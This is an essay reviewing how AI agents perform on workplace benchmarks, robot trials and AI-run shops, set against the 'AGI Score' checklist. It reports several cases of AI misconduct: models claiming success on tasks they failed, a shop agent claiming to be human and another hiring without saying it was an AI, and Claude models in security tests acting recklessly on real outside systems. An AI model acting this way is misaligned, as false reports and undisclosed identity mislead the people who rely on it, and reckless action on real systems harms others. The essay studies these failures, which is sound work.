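In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better harnesses account for some of the rise. The earlier agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while the later ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Newer models have come out since, so the current best rate is probably higher.

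In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on the AGI Score's checklist of abilities and completed about 1 in 60 Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard. The two measures share authors, including Hendrycks and Khoja.

Most of this gap is weak evidence of missing abilities. The AGI Score compares a system with a well-educated adult, while the Remote Labor Index compares it with specialists. Many well-educated adults could not produce an architect's floor plan either. Strengths can also offset a weakness in the AGI Score's sum, but a Remote Labor Index project fails if any part of it is bad enough. If a project needed five separate abilities and a model had a 57% chance of being good enough at each, it would complete about 6% of such projects.

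Human judges rated 45.6% of the agents' submissions poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, counting some as both. Some agents delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to weaknesses in skills that the AGI Score measures. Their main example is that agents could not check their own work and fix the mistakes, especially when this required looking at the result or trying it out. The AGI Score's checklist includes vision but not checking one's own work.

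The newer results support this reading. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely criticized it, so it added another agent to review each submission as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results, which suggests that agents could do better work than they delivered when they checked it themselves. Wang's experiment, in which a separate program decided what a model could do alone, suggested the same.

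Outside review by an AI also has limits. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan, options for arranging the furniture and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator and did not show the crude 3D model that the agent had built. A reviewer has to open the model to notice this, and AI reviewers often can't operate the software well enough to do so. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human judges with an AI, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human judges.

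Time horizons don't describe model performance on these projects, because the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Current models still couldn't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some that take people hours, such as digital art, in minutes. METR's curve summarizes software tasks well, but across the wider range of work, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

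### Office workflows and expert tasks

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a test with tasks that involve 47 simulated applications. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, based the test on the kinds of workflow its customers want to automate. In one task, a video meeting overlaps with a calendar event. The agent has to read a spreadsheet to find out which has priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with the identification numbers of both. Other records are irrelevant or misleading. A program checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places, and gives no partial credit.

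In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on AutomationBench at 9.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6% and GPT-5.4 at 7.6%. Shepard and Salimans had made tasks harder if models solved them easily, which partly explains the low initial scores. GPT-6 Astra later scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.8%, according to Zapier figures reposted in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*.

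Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 1.5% on the ordinary tasks. Small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100% when given a sheet that explained which functions of the applications to use, but not which data to enter. They could carry out the steps once they were given them, but they lacked the ability to find the steps and keep track of them. That ability is much closer to everyday planning than solving an itinerary puzzle is.

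Models also misjudged whether they had finished. Opus 4.7 declared success on 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 on 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91%. A model would handle some of the 12 emails on a list and then write a summary as though it had handled them all, or stop looking for a record after a general search found nothing. Under the compounding calculation, an agent that reports success after failing can no longer repair the error. Nobody has published the same breakdown for Astra, so it is unclear whether its higher score comes from fewer mistakes or better checking.

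*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more occupations. More than 250 industry experts helped write over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work. In June 2026, agents completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks, averaged over many combinations of models and harnesses. The best combination may have done better, and the figure does not cover the easier tasks. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, so a low score from June is weak evidence about models in December.

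### Given goals, hidden goals and chosen goals

All of these tests involve a goal that somebody else has set, but they differ in how much of it the agent knows.

| Test | What the agent knows about the goal | Who decided what counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, AutomationBench | A description of the task | The tester |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief | The client, with human judges |
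| ARC-AGI-3 | That it should win, but not how | The game's designer |
| Open-ended goal pursuit | Nothing, or only a very broad aim | Nobody in advance |

There is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out long software tasks when they are given the goal, but the evidence for other work is uneven. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, the best models can also infer a hidden goal at least as well as most people in small games with fixed rules.

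The ARC Prize Foundation lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities behind its test and defines it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. The games test a narrower ability, discovering a goal that the designer has already built in, as a person does when working out how to win an unfamiliar board game. They don't test whether a model can choose its own goals, such as deciding whether to play at all or what to do instead. The model's prompt already tells it to win, and the game confirms each correct guess by moving on to the next level. ARC Prize now says that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

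Even the tests of paid work leave out some of what people do in their jobs to work out what the goal is. Freelancers often have to ask what a client wants, but Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. AutomationBench gives one instruction and allows no questions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. It concludes that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole occupations.

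Hardly any tests measure how well an agent chooses its own goals, because benchmarks, like tests for people, need a success condition set in advance. Testers can come closer by giving an agent a broad aim, such as running a business at a profit, and letting it choose the smaller goals. Judging those choices may take months, and someone else has still chosen the main goal. ARC Prize says it is looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation in its next tests.

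## Robot trials and the place of motor skill

The agents in these long tests had to move nothing but a mouse pointer, and the same is true of systems tested for the AGI Score. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. If that is still true, a definition of AGI based on intelligence tests favours the abilities that machines acquire first.

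Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, argues in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that evolution made people so good at handling objects that they don't notice how difficult it is. It also argues that people can't put into words how to scrub a greasy pan, so the text that language models learn from contains little of that skill.

The company then tried a list of everyday chores that Benjie Holson had proposed as a robot Olympics, such as spreading peanut butter, using a key and turning a sock inside out. After training on less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks, its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A standard model previously trained on images and text, but not on robot data, completed none of the tasks after the same extra training. This fits the explanation that machines lack the right data.

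### How a model turns pictures into movements

Many of the robots in recent trials run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in 2025, is a common starting point. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a version that controls a simulated robot with two arms and a moving base. It works in a loop:

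1. Cameras on the head and both wrists each take a picture, which the model divides into 256 patches. The model also receives the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. A vision-language model processes the pictures together with a learned code for the task. In the more usual design, which *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes, the model reads a written instruction instead.
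3. A smaller network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into 30 commands, enough for about one second of movement. Each command has 21 numbers, which set the movement of the base, torso, arms and grippers.
4. The robot carries out commands from this batch, and the model looks at new pictures and plans the next one.

The action expert learns the third step from recordings of people steering the robot. During training, the researchers mix a recorded command with random noise in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1, and the network has to predict the difference between the two:

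noisy command = t × noise + (1 − t) × recorded command

target = noise − recorded command

If the recorded value for one joint is 0.4 and the noise is 1.0, the network is trained to predict the difference, 0.6. When the robot is working, there is no recorded command, so the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference a little at a time. Ten steps of 0.06 bring the value from 1.0 to 0.4. Different random starts can lead to different movements, so the model can learn that a hand may pass a cup on the left or on the right. A model that averaged the recordings might steer into the cup.

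### Household chores in simulation and on real robots

The largest standard test of such models is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which in 2026 had 100 simulated chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Each chore comes with 200 recordings of people doing it by remote control, about 1,950 hours across all the chores. A robot gets 1.5 times the average time people took. It succeeds only if it meets every goal condition, but it also gets partial credit, so meeting three of four conditions scores 0.75.

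Larchenko's team finished ninth. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports a higher result on the same public test. It also describes trials on real robots, as does *LM-X* (2026). The table compares success rates for whole tasks.

| Trial | Tasks | Attempts per task | Success | Comparison |
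|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, ninth-place team | 100 simulated chores | 10 | 27.3% | |
| BEHAVIOR, Shanghai group | 100 simulated chores | 10 | 45.4% | 40.6% without its system for correcting mistakes |
| Real robot, Shanghai group | 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings | 20 | 57.9% | π0.5: 26.7% |
| Real robots, LM-X | 7 tasks on four robots | 20 | 73.5% | π0.5: 36.4% |

Larchenko's team raised its partial score on the 50 chores from the 2025 challenge from 0.26, which won that year, to 0.37 in 2026, even though robots had less time. But results vary widely between chores. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-place entry, reports that the robot made microwave popcorn in at least 90% of attempts in each of three rounds but never made a pizza.

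Success rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports 74.5% and 57.4% on two simulated tests for a model trained on over 100,000 hours of robot data, but the same model scored about 14% on a third test, RoboDojo. Laboratories also choose the tasks on which they compare their own model with a rival's. Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025), in *RoboArena*, tried to avoid this by having evaluators at seven academic institutions run pairs of models against each other on real robots, without a fixed list of tasks. More than 600 trials produced a ranking of seven models, but the ranking doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

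The most important test of a general household robot is how it handles objects and rooms it has never seen. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that developers rarely demonstrate this, with folding laundry and tidying the main exceptions. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and harder items such as jeans with 75%, and a later model folded 50 new items in a new home. Household robots took two to ten times as long as people. The reviewers considered cleaning a whole kitchen well out of reach, because no robot had done every part of the job, and cooking simple meals even further off.

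Robots do much better on narrow versions of these tasks. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, and warehouse robots that pick up items with over 99% reliability. A warehouse can be designed around the robot, whereas a home changes every day. Moravec's observation therefore still holds for varied work in unfamiliar places, but no longer for all manual tasks.

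In 2026 there were also signs that skills can transfer from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, folded T-shirts with 80% success on a robot for which the company had no folding data. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company says this matches experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time. People fold T-shirts easily with their own hands, so part of the difficulty comes from the robot's body rather than the model.

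### Language models in control of a robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) connected ordinary language models directly to a wheeled robot with no arms and asked it to "pass the butter". The robot had to find a delivery, work out from the packaging which bag held the butter, notice that the person it was looking for had moved, and wait until the person had taken the butter. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, and no model noticed that the person had moved. Three people who operated the same robot through a web page completed 95%.

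The task needed no dexterity, and the people saw only what the robot's sensors showed, so a difference in judgment explains this gap better than the robot's quality does. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

AI models' ability to control robots can improve quickly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and conventional software calculated the joint angles. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of 40 specialized robot models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same arms, cameras and software.

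| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialized model overall (DM0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks that depended on understanding the instruction and worst on tasks that required precise movement. A single task with mahjong tiles showed the contrast Moravec described. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra select the correct tile, but it failed all 50 attempts at the task, which the best specialized model completed 90% of the time.

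Some of the weakness came from the harness, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that Astra's success rate at copying a sorting sequence rose from 36% to 98% with a leaner interface. Its success rate at picking an object from a moving conveyor belt rose from 4% to only 34%, so moving targets remained hard.

Larchenko and colleagues found the same when they put Astra in charge of 14 of the BEHAVIOR chores. At first it missed objects by centimetres because it estimated positions from ordinary images. Once it could measure positions from depth images, practise on other layouts of the same chore and save its notes, its average partial score was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for their trained model. The comparison favours Astra, since they picked chores on which their own model was weak. The simulation also paused while Astra was thinking, whereas a real pan on a hot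 stove would keep heating. A typical attempt took about 38 minutes, 17 times longer than the simulated events.

Mistakes matter more on real robots. Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials on physical arms after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged equipment. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models control a real two-armed robot in six tasks, including stacking bowls and capping a pen, with 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had an average partial-credit score of 48.4%, but models seldom completed a whole task.

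The failures often had physical causes. When a gripper held the thin wall of a bowl, its sensor gave almost the same reading as when it held nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper to check whether it held the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they already held. In another task, models stood a bottle upright in only 6 of 180 attempts, partly because the arm had to stretch almost fully to reach the bottles.

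Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the best score can't double much more than once from here, and the trend is weak evidence of when robots will become reliable. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, also graded the videos, including those of its own attempts.

### What a cup of coffee requires

The AGI Society's list of proposed tests for AGI includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. The Shanghai group's robot attempted an easier version, pour-over coffee in a prepared setting, which took about four minutes. The filter hangs from a ring that has to rest on the rim of the cup. If one edge of the ring slips inside the cup, pushing down can wedge it, so the robot has to lift the ring, line it up again and lower it.

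| Part of the job | What it requires | Credit in the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the filter, cup and kettle | Recognizing objects | Yes, in visual processing |
| Put the steps in order | Planning | Yes, 1 point |
| Repeat a method learned last week | Long-term memory | Yes, in memory storage |
| Pick up the filter without crushing it | Touch and fine control | None |
| See that one edge has slipped | Spotting an anomaly in an image | Yes, in visual processing |
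| Lift, realign and lower the ring | Fine control, and predicting how the ring will move | None |
| Pour steadily | Fine control with constant small corrections | None |

The robot's attempts to recover from mistakes show what the uncredited parts involve. When the robot failed at one of two filter steps and the basic model tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. The researchers then added a component that adjusts the next movement to the history of the attempt, and success rose to 94 and 82 out of 100. The arm, gripper and cameras were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from better control.

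### Driving as a narrow physical skill

Self-driving cars show that a machine can be physically competent without being general. A car must predict what other people will do and act within fractions of a second, and its mistakes can kill. Rivière and Denain still consider navigation the most mature ability in robotics, because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

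Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, and AGI Society includes them among the established benchmarks outside text. These comparisons are fair only if they count crashes per mile on similar roads, since a taxi that avoids difficult routes has an easier job. A car that crashed less often than any human driver still could not make coffee or learn a card game. If a definition of AGI included motor skill, one excellent physical ability would not be enough. The system would have to handle new objects and tasks, which robots in the household trials find difficult.

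### Actuators or part of the mind?

The same robot can perform very differently depending on what controls it, which is evidence against the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that motor skill is a matter of "actuators or sensors". GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5 with identical simulated arms, and the coffee robot recovered far more often with better control. People operating a robot remotely, using its own cameras and motors, also do chores that its software often fails.

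The argument holds for some failures. Physical Intelligence did not have its robot try to turn a dress shirt the right way out, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. More intelligence would not have helped, so a measure of the mind should ignore such cases.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, list motor control as an ability, but they separate carrying out an action from deciding what to do. On their account, the mahjong task shows good decisions and poor execution. Others argue that execution itself involves prediction, learning and planning. The Shanghai group's model supports this view, since part of the model predicts what the scene will look like next. Astra's strong reasoning did not give it precise control, though a better interface closed some of the gap. This weakens a defense that could be made of the AGI Score, that it already tests reasoning and planning elsewhere.

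People with paralysis provide the best argument for leaving motor skill out. Someone who loses all movement below the neck can still reason, plan, write and run a company, and a definition that denied them general intelligence would be absurd. But paralysis cuts the connection between the mind and the muscles, whereas a model that drops the cup has a working robot and still fails. Given the same robot and some practice, a paralysed person might well make the coffee. Paralysis therefore shows that a mind can be general without a body it can move, but not that clumsiness with a working body is the body's fault.

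A stronger claim is that understanding anything requires bodily interaction. Adults who become paralysed are weak evidence against it, because they moved normally for years beforehand. People born with severe motor impairments are better evidence, since many develop ordinary intelligence without ever handling objects in the usual way. They still see, hear and feel, and can ask others to move things, so their experience is evidence that understanding does not require movement, but it leaves open whether understanding requires the senses.

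Language models are an imperfect test of the same claim, since their developers may have trained them on some robot data. Zhang and colleagues secretly reversed the directions in which Astra's commands moved the arm. Astra still picked up the object in four of eight attempts, and in one of them it noted that it had had forward and back reversed. In Butter-Bench, however, models drove a wheeled robot towards stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. These models had a good deal of knowledge about physical situations but did not reliably take into account what body they had.

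The argument from paralysis would also count against testing sight and hearing, since blind and deaf people are generally intelligent too. Yet the AGI Score from Hendrycks and colleagues gives 10 points each to visual and auditory processing. They could answer that those points reward the processing of sights and sounds, not the quality of the eyes and ears, but they would then have to explain why controlling an arm doesn't also count as processing.

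## AI agents running shops and other work with little supervision

An agent that has to make a shop profitable must choose most of the smaller goals itself. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that looks for failures in AI agents, have let agents try this with real money. People do the physical work, such as stocking shelves and pouring coffee, but the agents still have to set priorities and keep promises for months while customers and staff interrupt them.

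### Four businesses

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. The instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend* told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. It lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic wrote that the company would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. The second phase used newer models and added customer records, inventory tools, payment links, and shops in New York and London. According to The Decoder, the new models and tools made the agent profitable.

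In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

Published figures for the shop's losses conflict. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on whether GPT-6 counts as AGI, puts the loss at $62,000 in four months. But Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing Spiegel Online, reports that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a local reporter who put the balance at $60,000. The shop had therefore probably used up about $38,000, and the $62,000 loss seems to be the remaining balance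 misreported.

Luna sold 800 items for about $25,000, but the AI model cost about $26,000 to run, so the shop would have lost money even if its stock, rent and wages had been free. If the AI bill came out of the same budget, everything else cost about $37,000, or $12,000 more than the shop took in. Some of that may be ordinary start-up spending. The balance is also a rough measure of the loss, because unsold stock has some value and, according to Huxiu, Luna fell behind on the rent.

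Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona. Within about a month, Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). In November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days its AI bill matched or exceeded its sales (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Early sales averaged roughly $200 a day, so unless customers in November were spending over $20 each, sales had fallen.

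| Business | Model | What the agent controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one (reported June 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Stock, prices and messages to customers | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two (reported December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | The same, with better tools and more shops | Few loss-making weeks |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (from April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stock, prices, hiring, rotas, banking | About $38,000 down after four months |
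| Café, Stockholm (from April 2026) | Google Gemini | Hiring, orders, suppliers, permits | Still unprofitable after seven months |

### How much a single shop can show

None of these businesses had a control group, and new shops run by people often lose money too. A fair comparison would give several people and several agents the same budget on the same street, which nobody has done. When Andon Market opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought this unlikely.

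The stories that reach the public are also a biased selection. Andon Labs looks for failures, and newspapers like funny ones. But the company now also offers a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents work.

People also did some of the managing. Felix Carson, who works at Andon Market, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and reviews serious decisions. The company wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help. An agent's results therefore depend partly on human help, and it is hard to say how much.

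A single case can still show that a failure is possible, and sometimes why it happened, as a single patient can in neuropsychology. Andon Labs can read an agent's messages and notes to find out whether it lacked a piece of information or had it and didn't use it. A case can also reveal failures that take months to develop, which the tests in the earlier sections could not.

### The errors, by ability

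**Priorities.** Luna's only target was profit, but many of its decisions had little to do with profit. It priced a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, though the label underneath gave the regular price as $25. It decided against price tags so that customers would have to phone it to ask, but the staff overruled it. After months it still had no permit for the awning and shop sign, which Carson thought a human manager would have dealt with long before. In Stockholm, Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove.

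**Tracking commitments.** Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The policy had been in Luna's memory, but Luna had failed to look for it. Shallice and Burgess similarly described patients who had formed the right intentions but needed a reminder to act on them. Leniency is another possible explanation, since Luna had already given warnings about the lateness.

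Mona's lapses look more like forgetting. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that once an old order drops out of the context window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". On some days the café had too much bread, and on others Mona ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Two visitors to Andon Market, John Torous and Jill Noorily, experienced poor follow-through as customers. They tried to buy two mugs in June, when Luna was offline and the employee had no authority to take payment. They then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other, and the mugs arrived broken.

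The agents noticed some problems but often chose a bad remedy. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 left over on the shop floor. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to pick it up, evidently without learning from his earlier answers.

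On the shop's thirteenth day, Luna wrote in the post *On Running a Real Business* that curation, pricing and relationships with suppliers would decide whether the shop survived. Luna then did badly at curation and pricing. This resembles the gap between monitoring and control that Wang found in his experiments, though an agent can also write a sensible paragraph about retail that doesn't guide its decisions.

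**Resisting unreasonable requests.** Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a similar machine to give away its whole stock. Andon Labs found in 2025 that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and Huxiu reports that Luna granted leave too freely. A model that can work out its margin may still agree to a bad price because its training has made it accommodating, so these failures can come from a tendency rather than a missing skill. The same tendency can be useful in a manager, and Carson praised Luna's flexibility when employees needed time off.

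### What went well, and what newer models changed

The agents did much of the office work of a small business. Claudius quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch speciality that employees had asked for. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with bakeries and got a permit for outdoor seating. Luna commissioned a mural, interviewed applicants by phone, and negotiated terms with local artists and traders who now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop. Luna made some job offers after calls of only 5 to 15 minutes, and did not always mention that it was an AI.

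The Next Web argues that every important decision by Luna so far followed a human prompt. That fits the dismissal but is hard to reconcile with the publication's own account of how Luna chose the stock and hired the staff. Luna does take initiative, but its standing instructions tell it to work proactively around the clock, and nobody knows how much it would do without that instruction.

Project Vend is the clearest sign of improvement between model versions, but Anthropic changed the tools and locations along with the models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. Revenue rose, but Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security and impostors. Andon Labs then moved on to full shops and cafés, where, according to Fortune (2026), a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Luna, which ran on a newer model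 than either phase of Project Vend, lost money, probably in part because a shop with a lease and employees is harder to run than a vending machine.

Outside retail, the best-known successes are single projects. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to GPT-6, said that it could work on one job for several days. In an OpenAI demonstration, an older model spent over 13 minutes building a job-hunting website for somebody changing careers, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Mona's mistake with the 120 eggs came from not asking this kind of question. Huxiu cautions that nearly all such examples come from OpenAI or from people with early access, and that OpenAI edited the demonstrations. All four businesses in the table started with models that their developers have since improved on, so a shop opened today might do better.

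### Models that mistook a real system for a simulation

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had acted on real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though they did not try to hide what they did. Luna lost sight of its own rules, while these models kept pursuing a goal without revising their assumption that they were in a simulation, where pursuing it would have been harmless. An agent needs to monitor its situation to avoid either mistake.

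### Would the AGI Score have predicted any of this?

Without AGI Scores for the models that ran these businesses, there is no way to check whether models with higher scores run better shops, but what happened can still be compared with the items on the checklist.

| What happened | Closest item in the AGI Score | Would a low score there have been a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Good job advertisements, emails and supplier searches | Reading and writing, 10 points | Yes, and a high score fits the success |
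| Mona forgot earlier orders | Long-term memory storage, 10 points | Yes |
| Luna did not look up its own policy | Long-term memory storage | Partly |
| Luna took an electrical cover for a coaster | Visual processing, 10 points | Yes |
| Luna heard "Olipop", a soda, as "lollipop" | Auditory processing, 10 points | Yes |
| Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer | Avoiding hallucinations, 4 points | Loosely |
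| Claudius sold goods at a loss on request | None | No |
| Luna overpriced goods and stocked what few people wanted | Common sense, and planning (1 point) | Hardly |
| Claude models ignored signs that a system was real | Avoiding hallucinations | Hardly |

The score is more informative here than its omissions might suggest. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025, and both Luna and Mona showed the same weakness, although they run on other companies' models. The memory item about a user's standing preferences is close to the attendance policy case. But in that item, an email prompts the system to apply a rule about commas, while nothing in particular prompted Luna to check its rules at the seventeenth late arrival.

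The last row shows a similar limit. In the hallucination item about Napoleon, the false premise is in the question itself and the system has no other task. The models in the security tests had to doubt what testers had told them while working on another task.

Luna had daily evidence that its prices and stock weren't working, because it managed the accounts and Andon Market displays its sales on screens in the shop. This weakens an argument that a defender of the score could make, that memory would fix most of the other problems by letting an agent learn which goods sell and at what price. Better memory would probably have left Mona with fewer gloves, however. Backlund, the other founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually, which is mostly how the checklist tests them, but perhaps lacked something more strategic.

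## What a full AGI Score would certify

The shop agent Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks and still lost money. Similarly, a system might pass every item on the AGI Score's checklist and still lack part of what people mean by general intelligence. The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term "construct underrepresentation" for a test's failure to cover part of what it is supposed to measure. For example, a driving test held entirely in a car park would show whether someone can steer and park, but not whether they can join a motorway.

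Messick also argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test. Passing the car-park test is good evidence that someone can park but weak evidence that they can drive. Whether the AGI Score leaves out too much therefore depends on what someone concludes from a score of 100%.

| Conclusion from a score of 100% | What else someone would need to know |
|---|---|
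| The system has the listed abilities | That the grading was fair and repeatable, and that human tests measure the same abilities in machines |
| The system is generally competent | How it does on the missing abilities and on long work in real settings |
| A condition in a law or contract is met | Who grades, which version of the checklist applies, who can appeal, and whether the threshold suits the purpose |

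### Having the listed abilities

A full AGI Score would certify, at minimum, that a system can do everything on the checklist. For Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, which most graduates have not. The weights don't affect which systems reach 100%, because a system that misses any item falls short, whether the item is worth 1 point or 4. Planning, for example, contributes little to a score of 57%, but no system can reach 100% without it. Abilities outside the checklist don't affect the score at all.

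A full score also depends on how the grader runs the tests. Suppose the checklist had 100 items and a system passed each on 80% of attempts. With one attempt per item, it would have practically no chance of a full score. If it had five attempts per item and needed only one success, it would fail an item only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of the time, and would get a full score about 97% of the time. A certificate would therefore have to include the number of attempts allowed. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results, whereas anyone can assign an AGI Score, including the company that built the system.

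Tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in machines, even when they are graded carefully. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones points out that standardizing a human test makes its procedure reproducible. Reproducibility doesn't establish that the adapted test measures the same property in a machine, or that the machine's memory, tools and prompts make its test conditions comparable to a person's.

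Graders could disagree about long-term memory storage, which is worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching a store of documents as a workaround, and suggest that a real long-term memory might keep adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that scratchpads have worked surprisingly well, and he considers it a detail whether a system stores memories there or in its weights. Burnell and colleagues would also judge a system by what it accomplishes and count its built-in tools as part of it. If a system did everything else on the checklist but remembered things only by taking notes, one grader might give it 100% and another 90%.

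### The case for leaving abilities out

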